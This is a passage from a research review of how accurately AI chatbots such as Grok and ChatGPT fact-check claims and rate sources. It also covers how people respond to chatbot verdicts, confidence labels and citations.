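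Current systems also differ greatly. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (ISD, 2026) tested them on questions about voting in the American midterms. Grok 4.3 gave fully accurate and complete answers 66% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5.5. ISD also marked down answers that left out something useful, so the other 34% were not all wrong. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) says he thinks Grok may be more right than wrong across many requests. He strongly advises against trusting a single answer about breaking news or images of conflict, which seems sensible.

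### What Grok's name does to a fact-check

In a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues tested whether the answers change people's minds. Reading a chatbot's fact-check, which takes a minute and is free to the user, affected the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. Naming Perplexity did not have this effect. Readers on X always see which bot answered, so the results with the name shown are more realistic.

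The split probably comes partly from Grok's reputation and its association with Elon Musk, not only from what it writes. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built chatbots that leaned left or right but had no famous owner. They found that both still shifted the trust of people on the other side, even when the answers were wrong.

Choosing a bot may soften the problem for the person who asks, since Republicans tend to pick Grok and Democrats tend to pick Perplexity. It doesn't help with everyone else in the thread, because an opponent who is corrected by the asker's favourite bot did not choose that bot.

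### Does Grok replace Community Notes?

Bobek and colleagues see Grok as an early layer of fact-checking that complements Community Notes. Of the 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about, only 4.9% received a note, even counting notes that were never shown publicly. In 85.7% of the cases where raters approved a note, somebody had asked Grok before the note appeared. The median request to verify a post came about six hours after the post, while the median approved note took 21 hours.

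Results from early 2026 are similar. Wack and Warren found a visible Community Note on only 3.3% of the posts that users had questioned, and about thirty Grok answers for every such note. Grok covers many posts that Community Notes misses.

Coverage is not the same as reach, though. Bobek and colleagues' median Grok reply had 44 impressions and no likes, and half of the replies in Mei and colleagues' study had 20 views or fewer after two days. A note, by contrast, appears under the post for everyone who sees it. Even 312 replies with 44 impressions each would add up to fewer than 14,000, against 6.8 million views for the fake airport video. (Replies under such a popular post probably did better than the median, but they would have had to do hundreds of times better to reach a comparable audience.)

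Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. According to Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project what would have happened without it. In the three months after the launch, note requests, active contributors, new notes and ratings were all significantly lower than projected. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial drop in proposed notes and suggest that chatbots may be more of a substitute for Community Notes than a complement, though they don't claim to have shown that Grok caused the drop.

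Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were neither more nor less likely to get an approved note, after adjusting for the posts' popularity and other features. Grok could still be replacing notes. If some contributors stopped writing notes altogether because Grok seemed to be doing the job, notes would become rarer on all posts, including those that nobody asked Grok about, and a comparison between posts would not show the decline.

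Zhou and Hou's approach can detect a decline across the whole platform, but three months is a short period for projecting a trend, and any other change at X around that time would look like an effect of Grok. Contributors may also have lost interest because so few notes ever appear, which *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) identifies as a risk to the system. Grok seems likely to have replaced some note-writing, but how much is uncertain. This is compatible with Bobek and colleagues' main finding, because Grok can answer thousands of questions that would never have led to a note while discouraging a smaller number of people from writing one.

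If people asked Grok instead of writing notes, Grok's answers would get worse as well, because it would have fewer notes to use as evidence. Its answers about the airport improved once it had a note to cite. AI note writers may make up for some of the lost notes, but not for the loss of human raters.

### Settling arguments or supplying ammunition

People often bring Grok into an argument that has already started. Mei and colleagues found that requests for fact-checks were more common deep in a conversation than at its beginning. They describe several roles for the bot, including "advocate", "adversary" and "truth arbiter", in which it decides a question that users dispute. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) examined 182,707 public threads and found that users often call on Grok to judge polarising political debates.

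Bobek and colleagues classed 12.5% of prompts as debate, meaning that users challenged a view or looked for arguments to support one. The category is not limited to politics and includes questions such as whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer. Debate made up 18.6% of prompts from people who appeared in the sample more than once, compared with 10.3% from those who appeared once. Verification was less common among the repeat users. The people who use Grok most may therefore care more about winning arguments than checking facts.

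Inconsistent answers make it easier to cherry-pick replies. If each reply about the airport video had an independent 31% chance of confirming it, someone who asked three times would have a 67% chance of getting at least one confirmation (1 − 0.69³). They could then post a screenshot of that reply and ignore the others.

People can also keep believing a wrong answer after it has been corrected. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* (2025) quotes a user who insisted that some disputed photographs came from Afghanistan and that "@grok is full of it", two days after Grok had corrected itself. A few other users lashed out at the bot for refusing to support their false beliefs. These users attacked the source of the verdict, much as users did with the rating bot on Lemmy, but a handful of examples can't show how common this is.

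Likes and replies don't settle the question either. Migliarini and colleagues estimate that Grok's posts received 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversation. Grok's answers may have resolved the disputes, or people may have ignored the bot and gone on arguing with each other.

None of these studies measured whether people in a real thread changed their minds. Wack and Warren recorded Grok's verdicts but not whether anyone accepted them, Bobek and colleagues did not measure trust, and Renault and colleagues ran their experiment in a survey, outside any argument. The studies also did not establish whether an answer makes the person who asked less likely to share a false post, makes the post's author more likely to delete it, or leaves onlookers better informed.

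X could find out by withholding Grok's answers from a random share of requests and comparing what happened next, much as Twitter once did with notes. Outside researchers might learn something from the 38% of requests that Grok left unanswered. But they would first have to show that those requests resembled the ones it answered, which is doubtful because X set tighter usage limits for people who didn't pay.

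## Chatbot verdicts on headlines and sources

The studies of Grok in public threads did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Private verdicts are easier to test, because researchers can choose at random who sees one and then ask what each person believes. An experiment with an early version of ChatGPT found that its verdicts did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, even though ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false ones. Newer chatbots are more accurate and more helpful, but people also tend to follow their incorrect verdicts.

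### ChatGPT's verdicts in 2023

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines. Half the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured Democrats and Republicans. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

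A control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw ChatGPT's verdict under each one, and a third could click a button to see it. A fourth group saw fact-checks written by people.

The verdicts came from ChatGPT 3.5 in March 2023. The researchers asked it whether each headline was likely to be true, then sorted its answers.

| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
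| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The next table gives the change in discernment compared with the control group, in percentage points. None of the changes for ChatGPT is statistically significant.

| | Belief | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's verdict always shown | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT's verdict optional | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Human fact-check | +18.1 | +9.0 |

The human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points but barely changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT probably achieved so little mainly because it was good at detecting false headlines, where even human fact-checks made little difference, and confirmed only three of the true ones.

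The chatbot's correct verdicts had few measurable effects. Belief did not fall significantly for the 18 headlines it rightly called false. For the three it rightly called true, willingness to share rose by 11.1 points, but belief did not rise significantly.

Belief in the four true headlines that the chatbot called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Spread over all 40 headlines, these two effects would account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment. However, the researchers had not planned this breakdown, and two or four headlines are too few to show how people generally react to such answers.

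ChatGPT's wording may help explain why an unsure verdict would make people believe a false headline. It often expressed doubt as "It is possible that...", which some readers may have taken as mild support. Of the 15 headlines ChatGPT was unsure about, 13 were true, so an unsure answer was a sign that a headline was likely true in this experiment, much as a missing tag was in the experiments on the implied truth effect.

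The comparison with human fact-checks favors the human ones because they were always right, opened with a plain verdict and described the publisher's reputation. They therefore combined a verdict with a source rating. The researchers added this group a year after the others, at the request of reviewers, so they could not randomly assign people between it and the other groups.

When the verdict was optional, people who looked at it were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. People chose which headlines to check and may have checked the ones they already found plausible, so this difference may not be a backfire effect. Comparing everyone who had the option with the control group avoids this problem, and the difference in discernment between those groups was close to zero.

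### How accurate newer models are

ChatGPT 3.5 did poorly on true headlines partly because they were more recent than the false ones, so they were less likely to be in its training data. Web search should help with recent headlines.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024:

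- **OpenAI:** GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a search version of each, and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini
- **Google:** Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash-Lite, Flash Thinking and Pro
- **DeepSeek:** V3 and R1
- **Meta:** three sizes of Llama 3.2

For each claim, the models had to pick PolitiFact's label from six that run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models by macro F1. This measures how well a model finds the claims that deserve each label without giving that label to other claims, averaged across the six labels. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would earn at most about 0.17.

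On a sample of 6,137 claims, the standard models scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning models scored only 0.06 higher on average. The scores are low partly because a model gets no credit for calling a "False" claim "Mostly false". The paper cites an earlier study in which GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when it only had to choose between true and false.

Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. The Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a source. The paper calls the overall gain from search moderate, which understates the gains for the OpenAI models.

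The researchers then gave the models summaries of the PolitiFact articles that seemed most relevant to each claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* presents this as evidence that models need better information more than better reasoning.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and when the models received six summaries, the one for the exact claim was among them 98% of the time. A model could therefore score well by copying the verdict. Copying would be useful when an old falsehood resurfaces, but a high score doesn't show that a model can judge a new claim from good evidence.

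All 15 models date from March 2025 or earlier. He and colleagues used the newer GPT 5.1 with web search for their politically slanted chatbots, mentioned earlier in connection with Grok. The chatbots had to answer "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite a fact-checking site where possible. They labelled between 80% and 91% of recent political headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot, the study and whether the headlines were true. ChatGPT 3.5 had labelled 15% of true headlines correctly.

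### Following right and wrong verdicts

In two studies by He and colleagues, 705 Americans rated how much they trusted eight headlines, asked a chatbot about each one, then rated the headlines again. The table shows the average change in their ratings on a five-point scale.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
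|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Incorrect | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, so these chatbots improved discernment without causing general scepticism. But a wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust by as much as a correct one raised it. Researchers call this acceptance of wrong AI output overreliance.

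A chatbot can still help on average. Based on the figures from study 1, excluding "Unverifiable" verdicts, it would need to be right about 51% of the time on true headlines and 37% on false ones to break even. At 85% accuracy on both, it would widen the gap in trust between true and false headlines by about 1.2 points, a large improvement. People who got a wrong answer would be worse off and would have no easy way of knowing it.

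The real gain is probably smaller than the measured one. Everyone had to question the chatbot before rating a headline again, and no group rated the headlines twice without it. Some people may have changed their answers because the experiment seemed to expect it. That can't easily explain why trust in true headlines rose after correct verdicts and fell after incorrect ones, unless people were deferring to the chatbot to please the researchers.

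The effect of uncertain verdicts is still unclear. The verdict "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, whereas ChatGPT's hedged answers in 2023 had raised belief in them. The wording may explain the difference, since "unverifiable" sounds more like a warning than "it is possible".

### Rating publishers

Chatbots also judge publishers, either when a user asks about one or when the chatbot chooses between search results. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer gave nine models the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1 for each. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4, o1-mini, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two Gemini models.

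On average, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the combined expert ratings that Lin and colleagues had compiled, and 0.79 with each other. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models learned from similar descriptions of the same outlets. If so, asking a second chatbot about a publisher is a weak check on the first one's answer.

Larger models more often declined to rate sites they knew little about, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, which belonged to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for aldf.org, the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

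In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B the text of 2,302 homepages and asked whether each site was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it rated reliable, and GPT-4o mini called a third of those unreliable.

That would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where most sites are reliable. Suppose a reader comes across 100 sites, 90 of them reliable. GPT-4o mini would wrongly warn her about 30 of the reliable sites and correctly warn her about roughly nine of the others, so about three in four of its warnings would be mistakes. (Part of the disagreement may arise because a homepage doesn't always reveal things NewsGuard checks, such as whether a site corrects its errors.)

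The models explained their ratings with phrases such as "neutral tone" for reliable sites and "sensationalism" for unreliable ones. In the later version of the study, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) warn that models may mistake a credible style for credible content. This worry is reasonable, because a propaganda site can easily adopt a neutral tone. But the phrases are only suggestive evidence of this mistake, because a model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer.

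Both teams found a political bias. Relative to the experts' ratings, seven of Yang and Menczer's nine models rated left-leaning sites more favourably than right-leaning ones. In Loru and colleagues' study, the models were more likely to call a reliable site unreliable if it leaned right.

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared credibility ratings from Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B with those of experts and the public. For 27 American outlets, the models' ratings correlated at 0.80 to 0.84 with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, at 0.36 to 0.44 with Democrats' ratings, and slightly negatively with Republicans'. The experts' ratings were also much closer to Democrats' (0.72) than to Republicans' (−0.47). The models' ratings may therefore be closer to Democrats' largely because they agree with the experts', which would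 not rule out bias if the experts are themselves biased.

Agreement with experts was higher than in Yang and Menczer's study, but that doesn't necessarily mean models have improved, because the outlets were few and famous. The experts' ratings may also have been in the models' training data. Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides appeared in 1.8% of GPT-OSS's explanations.

### Which source wins when facts conflict

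A model's rating of a source matters most when two sources disagree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this with 13 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They invented people, places and products so that the models could not already know the facts. Each model saw two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and had to choose an answer.

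The researchers first left the tables unattributed, then credited each one to an invented source. They measured the effect of the sources as:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

For example, suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 65% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media account, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

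Overall, the models preferred government agencies, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This ranking is sensible for facts such as a date of birth, but a government agency may be a poor source on its own misconduct.

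When a table from the same social media account appeared twice, all 13 models switched from trusting the government agency to trusting the account. They stayed with the government when two accounts shared a single table, so they were responding to repeated text rather than the number of sources. This could be a problem for chatbots that search the web, where dozens of sites may copy the same false story.

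Telling the models to ignore repetition helped only a little. Giving one small model both extra training and an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%, and the model kept most of its original preferences.

The models were also poorly calibrated about conflicts they could not resolve. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models assigned it an average probability below 13%, even with the sources named.

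A model's stated preference between two sources may not predict which one it follows. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with behaviour in 195 cases. In 38 of them, the model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when it had to answer a question. Yang and Menczer's ratings are therefore an uncertain guide to how chatbots choose between sources in practice. The tests required an immediate answer, and models that reason first might behave differently.

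*Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of eight news outlets, found that models that process both images and text treat some brands as more credible than others. According to the study, someone could exploit this to make false content look trustworthy.

### When the chatbot seems partisan

People generally accept an AI verdict on a checkable claim even if it goes against their party, as long as they don't think of the AI as an opponent. If they do, the verdict usually still influences them, but less.

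He and colleagues tested this by limiting one chatbot to left-leaning news outlets and the other to right-leaning ones, along with fact-checking sites. They also instructed each to reflect its side's principles. Participants saw examples of the outlets, such as the *Guardian* or Breitbart, and most recognised the slant.

In the first study, where everyone used both chatbots, a chatbot's perceived politics did not affect how much it lowered trust in false headlines. It mattered only when a chatbot that seemed politically distant from the user confirmed a true headline that was also politically distant. For example, a Democrat would gain less trust in a true story that flatters Republicans if the chatbot confirming it seemed right-wing to her rather than moderate. That caution is sensible, because a right-wing chatbot could be biased towards confirming such a story.

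When participants chose their chatbot in the second study, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot was less accurate on true headlines, labelling 80–86% correctly across the two studies, compared with 88–91% for the left-leaning one. People who insist on a chatbot that shares their politics may therefore get less accurate verdicts.

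An AI label with no obvious politics may work better than a human one for people who distrust fact-checkers. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, recruited 1,450 Republicans to use a simulated social media feed. The fictional posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Some posts carried a fact-check from an AI system, Community Notes or independent fact-checkers.

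The AI labels reduced engagement with false posts the most. The fact-checkers' labels had no reliable effect, and the effect of Community Notes did not hold in further checks. Overall, the labels improved discernment slightly. Engagement with misleading posts fell by 1.8 percentage points from 57.5%. Engagement also included comments and reactions, some of which may have been critical of the post.

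Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users. Horne's comparison of warnings suggests something similar about people who distrust news organisations, but neither study had participants question a chatbot or gave the AI a political reputation.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) gave ChatGPT a reputation for political bias in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT (running on GPT-4.1) then tried to talk each person out of one of these beliefs over three rounds of conversation.

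Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party, while a control group read nothing. A stronger version of the message also linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party and showed him with one of its leading politicians.

On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group and 0.86 points after the stronger message. The stronger message therefore reduced persuasion by 28%, and the milder message reduced it by 23%. In the control group, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% after the stronger message.

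People who had seen the stronger message wrote and argued more rather than disengaging, which suggests that they were defending their side. The loss did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, whose participants had to work out a chatbot's slant for themselves. DiGiuseppe and Robison instead told people that ChatGPT was biased against them. The tasks also differed. A chatbot can settle whether an event happened by linking to a report of it, but an argument about tax policy leaves more room for disagreement. In the survey experiment on Grok, people likewise divided along party lines only when they knew which chatbot had written the fact-check.

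Politicians have a strong incentive to accuse chatbots of political bias, and some evidence supports the accusation. In DeVerna and colleagues' PolitiFact test, the sources that OpenAI's search models cited were mostly credible but leaned left. Yang and Menczer found that telling a model to identify as an Independent reduced its political bias and brought its ratings closer to the experts'. That is worth doing for accuracy, but it wouldn't stop accusations of bias from weakening a model's influence. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats that ChatGPT favoured Republican sources and Republicans that it favoured Democratic ones, the same model lost influence with both groups.

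## Confidence labels, citations and warnings inside AI assistants

People tend to follow a chatbot's verdict whether it is right or wrong, so some sign of how far to trust each answer would help. AI assistants already provide three kinds. They give a confidence level, as a percentage, a "high" or "low" label or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". They also link to sources and display general warnings, such as a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. All three can change what people think of an assistant, usually slightly. There is less evidence that they help people catch its errors, although stated uncertainty has done so in some tasks.

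### What each sign would have to track

To be useful, an assistant's confidence labels need to be well calibrated and also show lower confidence on wrong answers than on right ones. An assistant that is right 85% of the time would be well calibrated if it labeled every answer "85% confident", but those labels wouldn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

Suppose that an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and puts a "low confidence" label on 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. A labeled answer has a 47% chance of being wrong (80 out of 170), and an unlabeled one has a 2.4% chance (20 out of 830). Someone who checked only the labeled answers could catch 80 errors, compared with about 17 if they checked 170 answers at random.

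A link is informative if it leads to a real page that supports the sentence and suits the question. If the assistant adds links to every answer, right or wrong, readers can't tell from the presence of a link whether an answer is correct.

A general warning is the same on every answer, so it can't show users which answers are wrong. It can correct someone who overestimates the assistant's average accuracy. Otherwise, it can at most make users more sceptical in general.

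### Readings of "85% confident"

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Americans who already used AI chatbots. The researchers first interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock answers to a medical question. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. The table applies their interpretations to an answer containing 20 statements.

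| Reading of "85% confident" | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | A 15% chance of an error somewhere |
| The share of the answer that is right | Three statements are wrong |
| The share that comes from the cited source | Three statements come from elsewhere, and the source itself could be wrong |
| The AI has already checked its answer | There is no need to check again |

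The first two readings differ more than they seem to. If each of the 20 statements independently had an 85% chance of being right, the whole answer would be error-free only 4% of the time (0.85²⁰). Several interviewees switched between readings during the same conversation. Most preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact, though others found them vague because nothing explained how the chatbot had calculated them.

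Interviews with eight young people can't show how common each reading is, but they give developers a good reason to state what the number refers to. One interviewee suggested marking the less certain parts of an answer, which would avoid some of the ambiguity.

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 people. Of these, 81% had received at least one inaccurate answer from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. Almost everyone said they checked answers at least some of the time, usually by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods. Even so, 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice.

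### Testing the labels

In the experiment, 5,151 people each studied one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

A control group saw only the answer. The others saw one of five signs:

- a "high" or "low" confidence label
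- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons plus a sentence that expressed confidence or advised double-checking

Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, so a dangerous dose could carry an "85%". This let them separate the effect of the label from the effect of the truth. Among the people who saw some sign of confidence, the average accuracy ratings on a five-point scale were:

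| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.77 |
| Incorrect answers | 3.62 |
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |

The confidence label changed people's ratings by about 0.15 points, as much as the answer's correctness did. The two effects did not significantly interact, so we can roughly add them. The gap in ratings between correct and incorrect answers would have been about 0.3 points if the chatbot had been confident only when it was right, and would have disappeared if it had been confident only when it was wrong. Labels that match accuracy could therefore double people's discernment in this task, but only because it was so poor to begin with.

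The type of sign made little difference. Answers with source icons received the highest accuracy ratings, but not significantly higher than the other versions. People trusted answers with source icons or plain "high" or "low" labels slightly more than answers with percentages (Cohen's d of 0.16 and 0.13, respectively), but not significantly more than answers with no sign.

People trusted the medical answers least. The effect of confidence on accuracy ratings did not vary significantly by topic, so the ratings don't support Warren and colleagues' suggestion that confidence signs work less well on medical questions, where people most want them.

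The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked for new ratings. People now trusted correct answers far more than incorrect ones (d = 1.9), and the type of sign they had seen no longer mattered. This is as expected, because a confidence label is a clue to whether an answer is right, and people who know the truth no longer need it. The result therefore doesn't show that such signs are useless in ordinary life, where nobody announces the correct answer. Their small effects before the announcement are a better reason to doubt that they are useful.

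After the announcement, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly, and suggest that assistants should err on the side of caution. Part of the difference may be that people who saw high confidence started with more trust to lose. An assistant that understated its confidence would also lead people to check answers that were right.

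Participants in the experiment didn't have to act on the answer and couldn't click on anything. People may pay more attention to a confidence label when they will be taking the dose themselves.

### Links that few people check

In spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). One group saw the answers with links, and another saw them without. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

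Links raised trust slightly, by 0.09 points, which is equivalent to one reader in eleven rating their trust one point higher. The effect was only moderately significant in the researchers' stricter test (p = 0.03).

To test whether the quality of the links mattered, Li and Aral replaced one link in some of the answers. The new link was broken for five questions and led to an irrelevant page for two. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Li and Aral concluded that links increase trust even when they are invalid or invented. The test was mild, since the researchers changed only one link and left the text alone, but it suggests that people rarely notice a bad link.

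Links significantly raised trust even in an answer that happened to be wrong. Google's answer about government policies to fight inflation recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". This was only one of nine topics, so chance may have contributed to the result.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no links, one link or five. For some participants, the links came from other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer. Links raised trust, and Ding and colleagues report that this was true even of the random ones, though people trusted those less than relevant links. Five links were no better than one. (Even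 the relevant links were not ChatGPT's sources. The researchers found them afterwards by searching Google for its answer.)

The evidence is weaker than it appears from the paper's statistics, because the comparison of zero, one and five links counts ten ratings by the same person as if they came from ten people.

Participants checked the links on only 193 of 1,976 answers, and checking meant just hovering over a link to see its address. They trusted the answers they checked less than the others. Checking may have exposed the bad links, or people may have checked answers they already doubted, as the researchers had predicted. When people checked random links, they trusted the answer about as much as answers without links (7.55 and 7.73). Seeing the address may have removed the undeserved trust, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to check links.

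Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people who verified an assistant's sources became better at judging when to rely on it, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Several people Warren and colleagues interviewed said they might not bother to check, and one said she would probably skip it if she was in a rush.

The source icons in Warren and colleagues' experiment did not significantly raise trust compared with no sign. This is compatible with the other two studies. An effect as small as Li and Aral's would be hard to detect when each person rates a single answer.

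### How often the links fail

Readers could reasonably trust an answer more for having links if the links were usually good. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten web-searching AI models 11,200 questions from expert forums, then checked 761,495 citations against the pages they linked to. An AI judge scored whether each page supported the sentence that cited it. It also identified the type of source, which the researchers used to score whether the source suited the subject. A personal blog, for example, might suit a cooking question but not a medical one.

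| | Page does not support the sentence | Unsuitable type of source |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 12.3% | 30.1% |

GPT-5 mostly chose reputable sources but often cited them for claims they did not contain. Claude Haiku represented its sources more accurately but drew almost a third of its citations from blogs and social media. A reader who judged GPT-5's answers by the publishers it cited would be badly misled. This is the usual weakness of source ratings, and it also applies to AI assistants.

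Models from the same company had similar faults. Differences between companies explained 88–96% of the variation in citation quality. Seo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the companies' search systems, which is plausible, but models from the same company also share much of their training.

Even a low failure rate can leave many answers with at least one bad citation. Claude Sonnet averaged 12.7 citations per answer. Only 13.1% of its citations lacked support, but 62.9% of its answers contained at least one unsupported citation. If failures were independent, that figure would be about 83%, so failures probably cluster in certain answers. When every kind of failure is counted, between 71% and 96% of answers had at least one flawed citation, depending on the model.

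These figures need some caution. The judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed well with human raters on samples of 200 items, but the researchers could retrieve only 58% of the cited pages. They call their failure rates lower bounds because many of the missing pages were on forums. That makes sense for the rate of unsuitable sources, but it's less clear that the missing pages would have supported the answers less often than the retrieved ones did. An unsuitable source can also be right. In one case, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, although some cited the US National Institutes of Health and others cited marketing blogs.

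### When stated uncertainty helps

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a label can help people catch an assistant's mistakes. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine to decide which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. On a comparison that the AI tended to get wrong, 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of search engine users.

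In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool built on GPT-3. Some saw plain answers, some saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and the rest saw those red highlights with all other measurements in green. On the difficult comparison, 26% of people who saw plain answers chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours.

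The highlights worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among those who saw highlights and opened with a full comparison of the two cars, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on an easy task, and 15 of 31 did on a difficult one that contained an error. A good confidence label should have this effect of making people check more when there is an error to find.

However, the experiment tested the highlights under ideal conditions. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one on the difficult task, so errors tended to be highlighted in red, and asking again tended to produce the right figure. A real assistant might repeat its error when asked again and highlight it in green the second time.

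Li and Aral's experiment seems to show the opposite. One group saw statements highlighted in green if a valid reference supported them and in orange if the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. On average, highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, and the abstract says it did so "whether that confidence is high or low".

That is misleading, because nobody saw green highlights alone. Participants saw some answers with both colours and some with only orange, and they trusted the orange-only answers 0.34 points less. If they saw the two versions about equally often, and x is the effect of using both colours, then:

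(x + x − 0.34) / 2 = −0.16, so x = 0.01

On these figures, using both colours barely changed trust, and orange alone lowered it by about a third of a point. The paper reports that both versions reduced trust, but nearly all of the reduction seems to have come from the answers that showed only doubts.

Lower trust in disputed claims may be an improvement. Li and Aral did not measure whether people's judgments became more accurate, so their result doesn't contradict the one about SUVs.

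*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested uncertainty expressed in words. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some participants, half of its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw an impersonal version, "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

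The first-person phrase made people less confident in the AI and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. The impersonal phrase had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the first-person phrase works better, but it plausibly might, because "I'm not sure" clearly refers to the AI, while "There is uncertainty" could mean that doctors disagree.

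| | Spatharioti and colleagues | Li and Aral | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
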